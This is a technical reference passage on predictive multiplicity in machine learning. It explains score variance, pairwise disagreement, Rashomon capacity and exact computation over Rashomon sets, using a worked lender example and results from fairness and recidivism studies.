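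For ordinary training, a trimmed range is more informative. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) proposes repeating the whole training process many times and reporting the width of the central 95% of each patient's scores. One or two outlying models among 1,000 would have almost no effect on this width. But the width depends on how the developer varies the training, and it can shrink as models are added. The interval covers 95% of the retrained models' scores, which does not measure the chance that it contains the patient's true risk.

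Singh and Castillo's lowest-score rule uses the lower end of the range. Among people released in 2019, it wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not return to prison, compared with an average of 43% for scoring systems trained without the fairness search. It missed 31% of those who did return, compared with 17% for those systems. The lower ends come from different models and are all chosen for being low, so a lender that used them as estimates of risk could also underestimate total defaults. For the six applicants, the lower ends add up to 2.2 expected defaults, whereas the baseline's scores add up to 3.0, the number who actually default.

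## Score variance and pairwise disagreement

Score variance measures how far a person's scores spread around their mean. Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two randomly drawn models give the person different decisions. Both measures use every model and weight each one by how likely it is. The viable prediction range uses only the person's lowest and highest scores, so one unusual model can widen it greatly.

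Both measures start from a probability distribution D over models. If h is a model drawn from D and m is person i's mean score under D, then

score variance = E[(h(xᵢ) − m)²]

where E means the average over draws from D. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is easier to read, because it is in the same units as the score.

For pairwise disagreement, let p be the probability that a model drawn from D gives the person the positive decision, which for the lender is "default". Two independently drawn models disagree if the first decides "default" and the second "repay", which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. So

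pairwise disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

This is zero when all the models agree and reaches its maximum of 1/2 when they split evenly. With equal weights on the lender's four models, the six applicants have these values:

| Applicant | Range width | Score variance | Standard deviation | Models deciding "default" | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .10 | .0017 | .04 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| B | .35 | .0180 | .13 | 3 of 4 | .375 |
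| C | .15 | .0030 | .05 | 1 of 4 | .375 |
| D | .15 | .0030 | .05 | 3 of 4 | .375 |
| E | .43 | .0235 | .15 | 1 of 4 | .375 |
| F | .05 | .0005 | .02 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Only g1 predicts that C or E will default, so the two have the same pairwise disagreement. But the variance of E's scores is about eight times that of C's. All of C's scores lie within .08 of their mean, while E's run from .12 to .55. The difference matters if the lender sets interest rates by risk.

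Neither formula contains a baseline, so the values stay the same whichever of the four models the lender deploys.

### Why one outlier matters less

Suppose 99 models score an applicant at .30 and one scores the same applicant at .90. The range is .60, but the standard deviation is only about .06 and pairwise disagreement is about .02. If the models instead split evenly between the same two scores, the range would still be .60, but the standard deviation would be .30 and pairwise disagreement .50.

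The range does put a ceiling on the variance:

variance ≤ range² / 4

This holds because the average squared distance from the scores to a point is smallest when that point is their mean. The variance therefore can't exceed the average squared distance from the middle of the range. No score is more than half the range from the middle, so the variance is at most the square of half the range. It reaches this bound only when half the models are at each end. For E the bound is about .046, roughly twice the actual variance. A narrow range guarantees a small variance, but the range can still be wide when the variance is small, as with the 99 models and their outlier.

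If all of a person's scores are on one side of a threshold of .50, their range is at most .50, so by the same inequality their standard deviation is at most .25. Anyone with a standard deviation above .25 therefore receives conflicting decisions. Below .25, the standard deviation alone doesn't show whether the decisions conflict. For example, the models disagree about C, whose standard deviation is only .05.

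### Three papers and their scales

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard deviation of scores to study how individuals are affected when developers adjust models to treat groups more equally. Long and colleagues trained ten models on the same data with different random seeds, then applied several standard adjustments. On data from a Brazilian college entrance exam, the adjustments cut the average gap in error rates between racial groups from .28 to .04, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the adjustments made scores more stable for about half the students and much less stable for the other half. An average over all the students might not show this, so the quantiles that Long and colleagues report are helpful, such as the standard deviation that 90% of people fall below.

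Adding a requirement, such as fairness, can increase multiplicity. Long and colleagues give an example in which a single cutoff minimises errors but fails the fairness requirement. Among the cutoffs that pass, two tie for the fewest errors, so the developer has to choose between them.

The other two papers work with decisions. Cooper and colleagues measure self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples of the data make the same decision about a person. This equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a model's decision is yes. They derive it from what they call variance, the average loss when one model's decision is compared with another's. If every mismatch has a loss of 1, their variance equals pairwise disagreement, 2p(1 − p), which is twice the ordinary statistical variance of a yes-or-no decision. Kulynych and colleagues double pairwise disagreement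 so that it runs from 0 to 1, and call the result disagreement.

| Source | Measure | All models agree | Three-to-one split | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (plain definition) | pairwise disagreement, 2p(1 − p) | 0 | .375 | .5 |
| Cooper and colleagues | self-consistency, 1 − 2p(1 − p) | 1 | .625 | .5 |
| Kulynych and colleagues | disagreement, 4p(1 − p) | 0 | .75 | 1 |

These differences are easy to miss when comparing results. Kulynych and colleagues describe a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. Models with strong privacy protection classified the tumour as malignant 58% of the time and benign 42% of the time. The paper reports a disagreement of about 97% for this patient, which is 49% on the scale used in this reference.

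### Estimating the measures from a sample

If the models are a sample, the formulas need a small correction. The expression 2p(1 − p) allows the same model to come up twice, and a model never disagrees with itself, so putting the sample's share of positive decisions p̂ straight into it gives a value that is slightly too low on average. With m sampled models, the unbiased estimator is

2 × m/(m − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

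Kulynych and colleagues use twice this expression. Cooper and colleagues write the correction in terms of votes. If B₀ of B models decide 0 and B₁ decide 1, their estimate of self-consistency is 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)). The estimate can fall just below 1/2, the theoretical minimum of self-consistency. For example, it is .495 when 101 models split 50 to 51. For scores, Long and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by m − 1 instead of m. This makes the variance estimate unbiased, though its square root still slightly underestimates the standard deviation on average.

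The lender's four models are the whole Rashomon set, so the table needs no correction. If they were a sample from a larger set, the estimates for E would be a variance of .0313 and a pairwise disagreement of .5.

Kulynych and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the estimate for one person can be from the true value. On their scale of 0 to 1, the error is, with probability at least 1 − ρ, no more than

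1/(m − 1) + 4m/(m − 1) × η(1 + η), where η = √(ln(2/ρ) / 2m)

With 5,000 models, the error is at most .08 with 95% probability, or .04 on the scale of 2p(1 − p). A bound that covers k people at once has 2k/ρ in place of 2/ρ, and it grows slowly with k because k is inside a logarithm. For 10,000 people and the same 5,000 models, the error is at most about .15 for everyone, again with 95% probability.

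Few developers can train 5,000 models, and with 100 the error bound for one person is about .63, which guarantees almost nothing. Kulynych and colleagues found by resampling that real errors were well below the bound. For a person on whom the models split three to one, the 95% error with 100 models, by the usual normal approximation, is about .17. This is enough to distinguish an even split from near-unanimity, but not to rank people whose values are close. Cooper and colleagues mostly use 101 models and report that larger numbers gave a similar distribution of self-consistency across people, though that distribution can be stable even if the estimates for individuals are still noisy.

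### The distribution is a separate choice

Score variance and pairwise disagreement require a probability for each model, which a Rashomon set does not include. For the same Rashomon set, pairwise disagreement for C is .375 with equal weights, .50 if the lender's training procedure produces g1 half the time, and about .02 if it produces g1 once in 100 runs.

Researchers have used at least three kinds of distribution, and they answer different questions.

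Retraining on the same data, with new random seeds or new noise, shows how much a prediction depends on chance within the training procedure. Long and colleagues vary the seed. Kulynych and colleagues vary only the noise that protects privacy and hold everything else fixed. For the simplest of their methods, which adds random noise to the finished weights of a logistic regression, they can calculate p exactly:

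p = Φ(s / (‖x‖σ))

Here s is the person's weighted sum of features before the noise, ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a person with s = .5 and ‖x‖ = 1, the score without noise is .62, and pairwise disagreement is .04 at σ = .25 and .43 at σ = 1. With no noise, disagreement is zero because training produces the same best weights every time. Other weights within ε of the best exist in all three cases, but training without noise never produces them.

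Bootstrap samples show how much a prediction depends on which cases happened to be in the training data. Cooper and colleagues draw cases from the training data at random with replacement, train a model on each new dataset, and hold the other sources of randomness fixed as far as possible. A logistic regression that gives identical results under every seed will usually give different results across bootstrap samples.

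The third option is to give every model in the Rashomon set equal weight, whether or not any training procedure would find it. The result then depends on whether models that give the same scores are counted separately, so equal weighting is less neutral than it looks. If the lender's list contained a second model that computed the same scores as g0 in a different way, pairwise disagreement for C would fall from .375 to .32.

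Infinitely many models can be weighted equally in more than one way. Suppose each model gives everyone the same score, which varies between models from .01 to .50, and the lender refuses anyone who scores .25 or above. If all scores in that interval are equally likely, about 51% of the models lead to refusal and pairwise disagreement is .50. If all values of the log-odds (the scale on which logistic regression adds up its weights) are equally likely over the same interval, the figures are 24% and .36.

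Some studies also include models that would not belong to any Rashomon set. Cooper and colleagues set no condition on accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues don't filter either, because discarding models for low accuracy after private training would break the privacy guarantee. Both studies' figures describe how unstable the training procedure is, and part of the disagreement may come from less accurate models. Long and colleagues, by contrast, keep only models whose loss is below a fixed limit.

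Banerjee and colleagues retrain many times and keep only the competing models, which gives a sample from the training procedure's distribution, restricted to the Rashomon set. In their experiments, they fine-tuned language models with different seeds and kept 100 whose error was within three percentage points of the lowest found. An estimate from such a sample is easy to interpret if the study reports both the training procedure and ε.

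A developer can also change the distribution by deploying an average of several models. If the models are independent draws, averaging k of them divides the variance of each person's score by k. On the Brazilian data, Long and colleagues had to average 30 adjusted models before the least stable scores were as stable as those of a single unadjusted model. On a dataset of US high-school students, 17 were enough.

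### Disagreement with the deployed model

An applicant may care more about the model that decided their case than about two random models. Cavus and Biecek (2025) use "obscurity" for the share of competing models that contradict this baseline model. With g0 as the baseline, the obscurity of C's decision is 1/4, because one of the four models contradicts g0. If the lender deployed g1 instead, obscurity would be 3/4. Pairwise disagreement is .375 in both cases, so it does not show whether the deployed model is in the minority.

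Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that any one model reverses, which is 2/6 for the lender. Averaged over people, obscurity equals the average share reversed across all four models, which is 1/6. Obscurity for the dataset therefore can't exceed discrepancy.

Marx and colleagues define "discrepancy" for a whole dataset, but Banerjee and colleagues also use the word for single cases, to mean a mismatch between whether a prediction is wrong and whether an audit flags it.

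### How much average disagreement the error rate allows

Singh and Castillo applied self-consistency to their 78 scoring systems for Catalan prisons, with every system weighted equally. They also proved how low the average over people can go for any finite set of yes-or-no models. If r of K models are wrong about a person, the other K − r are right, so r(K − r) pairs disagree. The total is highest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. If L is the average error rate, u = KL, and d is the fractional part of u, then

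average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [u(K − u) − d(1 − d)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

For the lender, K = 4 and L = 1/3, so two different models must agree on at least 44% of decisions on average. They actually agree on 67%. When K is large, average pairwise disagreement can't be much higher than 2L(1 − L). Accurate models must therefore agree about most people on average, even when ambiguity is 100%.

Singh and Castillo observed 91% agreement, far above the minimum their theorem requires. Their scoring systems without the fairness search were wrong about roughly 35% of people released in 2019. At that error rate, 78 systems could agree as little as 54% of the time. The average agreement was also stable when they drew smaller pools of 5 to 25 systems, so it does not seem to depend on the exact pool size.

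The 91% still depends on the distribution over systems. The systems came from ten runs of a search for accurate and fair models and were weighted equally, but a prison service would not be equally likely to arrive at each one.

### Sending unstable cases to a person

Because pairwise disagreement describes individuals, a developer can use it to decide which cases a model should not handle. Cooper and colleagues let a group of models abstain when self-consistency is below a chosen level. Their main experiments set this level at .75, which requires about 85% of the models to support a decision. With random forests on the COMPAS data, the models abstain for almost half of the people. On a census dataset about income, disagreement was a useful warning of error. Single models had an error rate of 17%. With abstention, the rate was 8% among the people who received a decision, and it would have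 been close to 40% among the rest.

Disagreement between models does not flag every error, because models can agree and all be wrong. Comparing only yes-or-no decisions also hides how close the scores were to the threshold. Banerjee and colleagues therefore propose a consistency score. It equals the ensemble margin, which is the distance between the models' average score and 1/2, minus the average amount by which the models' scores change when the input changes slightly. Cases with low consistency go to a human reviewer.

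Margin and variance can rank people differently. C's average score is .47 and E's is .33, so their margins are .03 and .17. If the lender deployed the average of its four models, C's score would be closer to the decision threshold than E's, although E's scores vary far more.

In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues used fine-tuned language models to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. The audit missed about 40% of the wrong predictions with one model, about 25% with three, and about 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came from the first ten models.

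### Two accounts of arbitrariness

Average-case and worst-case measures can give opposite impressions of the same models. In the earlier example of 1,000 models that are each wrong about a different one of 1,000 people, ambiguity is 100%, but pairwise disagreement is only 0.2% for each person.

Cooper and colleagues consider a decision arbitrary when the models split so evenly that picking one at random is like tossing a coin. By this definition, none of the 1,000 applicants received an arbitrary decision, which seems right if the lender trained a model and used it. Under the worst-case account, the lender must justify its choice whenever an equally accurate model, however rare, would have approved the applicant.

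A developer can lower pairwise disagreement without making any decision better justified, which is a problem for the average-case account. A lender that always uses the same data and random seed gets the same model every time, so its pairwise disagreement is zero. Kulynych and colleagues make a similar point that choosing among equally qualified job candidates in alphabetical order is repeatable but still arbitrary. Long and colleagues acknowledge that competing models can exist even when training involves no randomness.

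High pairwise disagreement among competing models is better evidence of arbitrariness than high ambiguity, because a few rare models can't produce it. Low disagreement is much weaker evidence that a decision is sound, because it covers only the kinds of variation included in the distribution of sampled models. A study that varies only the random seed, for example, doesn't test the choice of features, data or model type. An applicant refused by 99% of a lender's retrained models might still have been approved by an equally accurate model built from different features.

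## Rashomon capacity

Hsu and Calmon designed Rashomon capacity to measure how widely competing models' scores for one person vary. It works with any number of classes and ranges from 1, when all the models agree exactly, to the number of classes. Unlike score variance and pairwise disagreement, it does not require a researcher to choose a distribution of models.

With c classes, a model gives each person a score vector of c numbers that add up to 1. Applicant E's vector under the baseline is (.30, .70), a 30% chance of default and a 70% chance of repayment.

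### Four requirements

Hsu and Calmon start from four properties that a measure of one person's multiplicity should have:

- It lies between 1 and c.
- It equals 1 only if all the models give the person the same score vector.
- It equals c only if, for every class, some model predicts that class with certainty.
- It never falls when more score vectors join the set.

Ambiguity and discrepancy do not qualify, because they are shares of a dataset and can be zero even when scores differ.

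More than one formula meets these four requirements. One that is much simpler than Hsu and Calmon's adds up the highest score that any model gives each class. With two classes, the total is 1 plus the width of the viable prediction range, or 1.43 for E. Hsu and Calmon's formula, which builds on a standard way of comparing probability distributions, gives E 1.12.

### A centre, an average and a set of weights

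Suppose outcomes follow the probabilities p, but a forecaster uses q. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the forecaster's average log loss minus the average log loss of someone who uses p:

D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ)

KL divergence is zero if p and q are the same, and positive otherwise. Because the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. The order of p and q matters. If E's true risk of default is 55% and the forecast is 12%, the divergence is .77 bits, but swapping the two figures gives .59. Hsu and Calmon considered using log loss, but it is usually positive even when all the models agree. They therefore subtract its lowest possible value, which leaves KL divergence.

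To get from divergence to capacity, give each competing model j a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. Then find the central score vector q that makes the weighted average divergence of the models' vectors from q as small as possible. This is always the weighted average of the vectors. Next, choose the weights that make the resulting average divergence as large as possible, and raise 2 to that power:

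C = max_w min_q Σⱼ wⱼ D(pⱼ‖q)

Rashomon capacity = 2^C

For E, equal weights on the lender's four models put the centre at a 33% risk of default, and the average divergence from it is .08 bits. Putting all the weight on one model would make the average divergence zero. It is largest, at .16 bits, when g3 has a weight of 53%, g1 has 47%, and g0 and g2 have none. The centre is then at 32%, and the Rashomon capacity is 2^.16, or 1.12.

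*Intrinsic Capacity* (2017), a paper on communication channels, uses a textbook test for whether the weights are the best possible. All the models with positive weight must be equally far from the centre, and no other model may be further away. E's weights pass, because g1 and g3 are both .159 bits from the centre and the other two models are within .003 bits of it. C is therefore the radius of the smallest "circle" around all of a person's score vectors, with KL divergence as the distance. Hsu and Calmon also discuss the diameter, the largest divergence between any two of the vectors, which for E is .77 bits, nearly five times C. They reject the diameter partly because it is infinite if one model gives zero probability to a class that another gives positive probability.

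*No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* (2012) proves that the best weights are all below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. With two classes, the lowest and highest scores therefore each receive more than 37% of the weight, even if only one competing model in a thousand produces them.

*Minoration via Mixed Volumes and Cover's Problem for General Channels* (2020) notes that, for channels in general, the centre is unique but the weights may not be. Models g0 and g2 both score A at .90, so any split of the weight between them gives A the same capacity. For the same reason, adding a duplicate model leaves Rashomon capacity unchanged, but can change pairwise disagreement under equal weights.

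### Channel capacity, in bits or as a power

The exponent C is the capacity of a communication channel, which gives the measure its name. A channel turns an input into an output with some randomness, and its capacity is the most information that one output can carry, on average, about the input. Here the input is a model, and the output is a class drawn at random according to that model's scores for the person. If all the models give the same scores, the class carries no information about which model it came from, and C is zero. If c models each predict a different class with certainty, the class identifies the model, so C is log₂ c and 2^C is c.

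Papers use the name "Rashomon capacity" for both C and 2^C. Hsu and Calmon define it as 2^C, while *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) defines it as C. With two classes, a value of 1 therefore means perfect agreement under Hsu and Calmon's definition but the greatest possible conflict under Heilmann and colleagues'.

The number of classes also determines the maximum capacity. Heilmann and colleagues found higher capacities for recognising handwritten digits than for predicting income or occupation, and suggest that the digit problem may be more complex. But the digit task has ten classes and the other tasks have two, so the maximum is 3.3 bits for digits and 1 bit for the others.

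### At most one model per class

A Rashomon set may contain infinitely many models, but Hsu and Calmon prove that at most c of them are enough to give one person's capacity. Suppose the best weights are spread over many models. Their score vectors all have the same divergence C from the centre, which is their weighted average. Each vector's entries add up to 1, so only c − 1 of them can vary freely. By Carathéodory's theorem, some set of at most c of these vectors, with new weights, has the same average. Each vector in that set still has divergence C from the centre, so their average divergence is also C.

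In communication engineering, for example, *On the Capacity-Achieving Input of the Gaussian Channel with Polar Quantization* (2022) applies a related theorem to show that a channel with finitely many outputs needs no more distinct inputs than outputs.

The c models can be different for each person. E's capacity comes from g1 and g3, B's from g2 and g3, and C's from g1 and g2. A dataset of 1,000 people and two classes could therefore require up to 2,000 models. Often far fewer are enough, because one model can give extreme scores to many people. For the six applicants, g1, g2 and g3 give the same capacities as all four models. Hsu and Calmon look for such a subset by starting with one model and repeatedly adding whichever model raises the average capacity most. On the COMPAS data, ten models chosen this way captured most of the score variation among all 163 models. Hsu and Calmon suggest showing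 such a subset to the people responsible for a decision, who can then choose how to resolve conflicts between the scores.

### The two-class formula

*Intrinsic Capacity* proves that one of a person's score vectors adds nothing to the capacity if it is a weighted average of others in the set. With two classes, a single number describes each vector, and every score between the lowest and the highest is a weighted average of those two. The capacity therefore depends only on the two ends of the viable prediction range.

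If the ends are a and b, the best centre is equally far from both. Solving for it gives

C = log₂(1 + 2^(−s)) + a·s − H(a), where s = (H(b) − H(a)) / (b − a)

and H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The applicants have these values:

| Applicant | Viable prediction range | Width | C in bits | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .80 to .90 | .10 | .014 | 1.01 |
| B | .40 to .75 | .35 | .093 | 1.07 |
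| C | .40 to .55 | .15 | .016 | 1.01 |
| D | .45 to .60 | .15 | .016 | 1.01 |
| E | .12 to .55 | .43 | .159 | 1.12 |
| F | .05 to .10 | .05 | .007 | 1.00 |

For two classes, then, Rashomon capacity adds no information to the viable prediction range, although it can rank people differently from the range's width. A's range is a third narrower than C's, but their capacities are almost the same, because KL divergence gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. A range from .01 to .11 has a capacity of .038 bits, about five times that of a range from .45 to .55. This weighting makes sense if forecasts are scored by log loss. It makes less sense for a lender whose interest rate rises by the same amount with each percentage point of risk.

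With three classes, the range of scores for one class no longer determines the capacity. Suppose the lender's classes are "on time", "late" and "default", and two models give an applicant the score vectors (.8, .1, .1) and (.1, .8, .1). The capacity is 1.36. Adding a third model with the vector (.1, .1, .8) raises it to 1.58, although the scores for "on time" still range from .1 to .8.

There is no equally short formula for more than two classes, so Hsu and Calmon use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the weights. It starts from any positive weights, such as equal ones. Each round computes the centre and each model's divergence from it, multiplies each weight by 2 to the power of that model's divergence, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Each round also limits C, which is at most the largest divergence and at least the logarithm of the weighted average of those powers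 of 2. The algorithm stops when these two limits are close enough. For E, the first round with equal weights on all four models gives limits of .083 and .171 bits.

### Large differences, small values

Rashomon capacity can be small even when the models differ greatly. If the models' estimates of an applicant's risk of default range from 12% to 55%, the capacity is only 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 2. Hsu and Calmon list this as a limitation and attribute it to the convexity of KL divergence, adding that any strictly convex divergence would cause the same problem.

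The channel gives another way to see it. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether the risk behind it was 12% or 55%, because both repayment and default are quite possible at either level. The capacity measures that weak evidence, whereas the lender's interest rate depends on the risk itself. For ranges centred on .50, doubling a narrow range roughly quadruples C:

| Range | Width | C in bits | Rashomon capacity |
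|---|---|---|---|
| .45 to .55 | .10 | .007 | 1.01 |
| .40 to .60 | .20 | .029 | 1.02 |
| .30 to .70 | .40 | .119 | 1.09 |
| .20 to .80 | .60 | .278 | 1.21 |
| .10 to .90 | .80 | .531 | 1.44 |
| .05 to .95 | .90 | .714 | 1.64 |
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |

Hsu and Calmon advise that a capacity above 1.1 may already mean a significant difference in scores. The formula supports this, because a range of scores must be about .24 wide to reach 1.1 even next to 0 or 1, where a given width produces the highest capacity, and any range wider than .43 exceeds 1.1.

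Some of the other figures in Hsu and Calmon's appendix do not match their definition. For scores of .10 and .50, the appendix gives a capacity of 1.3, but the formula gives 1.11. The appendix also puts the capacity above 1.8 whenever two scores differ by more than .70. By the formula, a difference of .70 gives a capacity between 1.31 and 1.42, and a capacity of 1.8 requires a difference of about .95. A case study on the COMPAS data reports capacities above 1.2 for 15 people, but for one of them, a 25-year-old whose scores ran from .194 to .498, the formula gives 1.05. Recomputing capacities from the scores is therefore safer than comparing new results with these benchmarks.

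For a two-class problem, a developer should report the range alongside the capacity, because "12% to 55%" is much easier to understand than 1.12. Capacity is more useful with many classes, where a separate range for each class would be hard to read. For a whole dataset, Hsu and Calmon report the mean capacity among the 1% and the 5% of cases with the highest values, and point out that each of these cases is an individual with conflicting predictions.

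### Capacity on scores and on decisions

A decision can also be written as a score vector, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. For these vectors, Rashomon capacity is the number of different classes that competing models assign to a person. It equals 2 for B, C, D and E, and 1 for A and F.

The two versions can differ greatly. C's capacity is 1.01 on scores and 2 on decisions, because the scores are close together but on opposite sides of the threshold. Hsu and Calmon give a three-class example with the vectors (.49, .51, 0) and (.51, .49, 0), where the capacity is close to 1 on scores and exactly 2 on decisions. The value of 2 means that the models' decisions are split between two of the three classes. Ambiguity would count this person the same way if the decisions were split between all three.

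Hsu and Calmon also state that ambiguity measures the share of people with non-zero Rashomon capacity. "Non-zero" must refer to the exponent, C. The statement is true for decisions but not for scores. All six applicants receive different scores from different models, so all six have a non-zero C on scores, but ambiguity is 4/6. On decisions, C is above zero for exactly the four ambiguous applicants. With two classes, the average capacity on decisions is always 1 plus the ambiguity, so here the average is 1.67.

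### The size of the Rashomon set

A Rashomon set with more models does not necessarily have a higher capacity. Hsu and Calmon compare a set of three models that give a person scores of .45, .50 and .60 with a set of two that give .85 and .10. By the formula, the capacity is 1.01 for the three models and 1.37 for the two. Neither set contains the other, so the fourth requirement still holds.

The Rashomon ratio, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr proposed in 2019, directly measures the size of the Rashomon set as a share of the hypothesis class. The lender's ratio is 1 when the metric is the error rate. Under log loss, with g0 as the baseline and ε = 0, it is 1/2 because only g0 and g3 qualify. For an infinite class, the ratio is the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the class in the space of the models' weights.

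The Rashomon ratio describes how easy good models are to find, not whether they agree about anyone. It also depends on the size of the hypothesis class. Suppose a model has one weight, which can range from −10 to 10, and the competing models have weights from 1 to 2. The ratio is 5%. If the developer allows weights from −100 to 100 and no new models qualify, the ratio falls to 0.5%, although the predictions in the Rashomon set are unchanged. For neural networks with millions of weights, Hsu and Calmon's estimates of the ratio were almost all zero, even where many people had conflicting scores.

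A variant, the pattern Rashomon ratio, counts distinct patterns of decisions instead of models. Since g0 and g3 make the same six decisions, the lender's four models produce three patterns, and under log loss the ratio is 1/3. Differences in weights that change no decision don't affect this ratio. But the number of possible patterns doubles with each additional person, so the ratio is impractical for large datasets.

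*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports that larger sampled sets did not always have higher ambiguity. On tabular data, the largest sets came from shuffling the training cases and from dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training. However, the main source of disagreement was the network's random starting weights.

A high capacity can also come from weaker models. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, adapted Rashomon capacity to whole datasets and to regression, so their values are not directly comparable with those for individuals. They compared Rashomon sets of decision trees with sets that could include several types of model, such as neural networks and boosted trees. The sets of decision trees tended to have higher capacities but worse Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities).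 One likely reason is that a tolerance of 5% of the baseline's loss is a larger margin when the baseline is worse. On the COMPAS data, however, the mixed set had better predictions and a higher capacity, so weaker models can't explain all the measured multiplicity.

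## Computing the measures over the whole Rashomon set

For a few kinds of model, researchers can compute some of the measures over the whole Rashomon set without sampling. Estimates from samples can be judged against these exact values. A sample can reveal a competing model that changes the decision about a person, but it can also miss one, so showing that no such model exists requires a calculation over the whole set.

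The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes enumeration, which lists every competing model, from methods that find the extremes of the set without listing every model. The extremes are enough to compute worst-case measures, but average-case measures need the full list or a formula for the shape of the set.

| Models | Metric | Method | Exact results |
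|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | error rate | integer programs | ambiguity, discrepancy |
| Logistic regression | log loss | constrained refitting, non-linear integer program | ambiguity and discrepancy for scores |
| Ridge regression | squared error plus a penalty | formula | range of each prediction |
| Small decision trees | error rate plus a penalty per leaf | enumeration | all the measures |

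### Integer programs for linear classifiers

An integer program is a problem of choosing whole-number values for variables to minimize or maximize a weighted sum within linear constraints. In a mixed-integer program, some of the variables can take any value. In the programs that Marx and colleagues wrote for linear classifiers, the classifier's weights can take any value, and each person has a variable that is either 0 or 1.

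For discrepancy, the solver looks for the classifier that agrees with the baseline about as few people as possible while staying within the error tolerance:

minimise Σᵢ aᵢ subject to (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢh₀(xᵢ)(1 − aᵢ) ≤ ε

Outcomes yᵢ and decisions h₀(xᵢ) are +1 or −1 here, and aᵢ is 1 if the new classifier agrees with the baseline about person i. The constraint adds up the change in the error rate. Agreement contributes nothing, while a disagreement adds one mistake if the baseline was right and removes one if it was wrong. The lender's model g1 disagrees with the baseline about C, whom the baseline gets wrong, and E, whom the baseline gets right. The two terms cancel, so g1 qualifies even at ε = 0.

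Another set of constraints links each aᵢ to the weights. If aᵢ is 0, the person's weighted sum must fall on the opposite side of zero from the baseline's decision, by at least about 0.0001. If aᵢ is 1, a large constant removes this requirement.

As printed, the program lets the solver set aᵢ to 1 even when the two classifiers disagree. The solver could then leave new mistakes out of the error constraint and return a classifier outside the Rashomon set. An implementer should add the reverse constraint or check the returned classifier's error rate. The COMPAS classifier described earlier passes this check, since its training error is within one percentage point of the baseline's.

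Computing ambiguity requires solving one optimization problem per person. For person i, the solver finds the most accurate linear classifier gᵢ that reverses the baseline's decision about that person. Person i is ambiguous exactly when gᵢ's error rate is at most R(h₀) + ε.

The tolerance does not appear in these programs, so solving them once gives ambiguity for every value of ε. Suppose again that the lender refuses applicants at .58 instead of .50, so the baseline is wrong only about C. The most accurate model that changes B's decision is g2, and the most accurate one that changes D's is g1. Each makes two mistakes. No model changes the other four decisions. Ambiguity is therefore zero when ε is below 1/6, and 2/6 when ε is 1/6 or more.

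Computing discrepancy requires solving a separate program for each ε, but error rates change only in steps of 1/n, so there are finitely many tolerances to consider. Marx and colleagues solve the programs in order of increasing ε. A classifier that meets one tolerance also meets every larger one, so the solver can start each program from the previous solution.

Solvers usually work by branch and bound. They divide the possible solutions into branches, calculate how good any solution in a branch could be, and discard the branch if they have already found a solution at least that good. A solver that runs out of time therefore still has its best solution so far and a proven limit on how much better the optimum could be, which together bound the measure from both sides. Suppose it stops after finding a competing classifier that agrees with the baseline on 830 of 1,000 people, and proving that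 none agrees on fewer than 790. Discrepancy is then between 17% and 21%.

When the solver stops early, each person is classed as ambiguous, not ambiguous or unresolved. Suppose the baseline error is 32.7% and the tolerance is one point, so the limit is 33.7%. A person is ambiguous if the solver has found a classifier with 33.5% error that reverses their decision, even if a better one exists. They are not ambiguous if the solver has proved that every classifier that reverses it has an error of at least 34%. The case is unresolved if the best such classifier found has 34.2% error and the proven lower bound is 33.1%. Counting only the people known to be ambiguous gives a lower bound on ambiguity, and adding the unresolved cases gives an upper bound.

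Marx and colleagues allowed six hours per dataset to solve all the ambiguity programs. The COMPAS training data covers roughly 4,300 people, so this is about five seconds per person, although people with identical features can share a program.

Log loss would be easier to optimise than the error rate, but Marx and colleagues warn that using it instead could make the result too high or too low.

### Refitting a logistic regression

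The problem is easier when log loss is the metric. Watson-Daniels and colleagues refit the logistic regression many times, each time requiring one person's score to be at least a chosen value p if p is above their baseline score, or at most p if it is below. A score of at least p is the same as a weighted sum of at least ln(p/(1 − p)), which is a linear constraint on the weights, so each refit is a convex problem. Its solution has the lowest loss of any model that moves the person's score that far. The researcher then keeps the refitted models whose loss is within ε of the baseline's. Here too, the same fits can be reused for every ε.

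The spacing of the grid affects the results. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use 11 values: .01, .99 and every multiple of .10 between them. Suppose a logistic regression gives someone a baseline score of .30 and a true range of .12 to .55. On this grid the range appears to be .20 to .50, which is .13 too narrow. The grid still correctly identifies this person as ambiguous at δ = .20, because .50 is on the grid and is exactly .20 above the baseline score. Someone with a baseline score of .35 and a true range of .25 to .57 is also ambiguous at δ = .20, but the grid doesn't detect it, because the refit at .50 changes the score by only .15 and the refit at .60 exceeds the loss tolerance.

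The method therefore computes ambiguity exactly if the grid includes g₀(xᵢ) − δ and g₀(xᵢ) + δ for each person (g₀ is the baseline) and the metric is the loss that the refitting minimises. Otherwise it gives a lower bound. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used the same 11 grid values for everyone, so it is safest to read their ambiguity figures as lower bounds.

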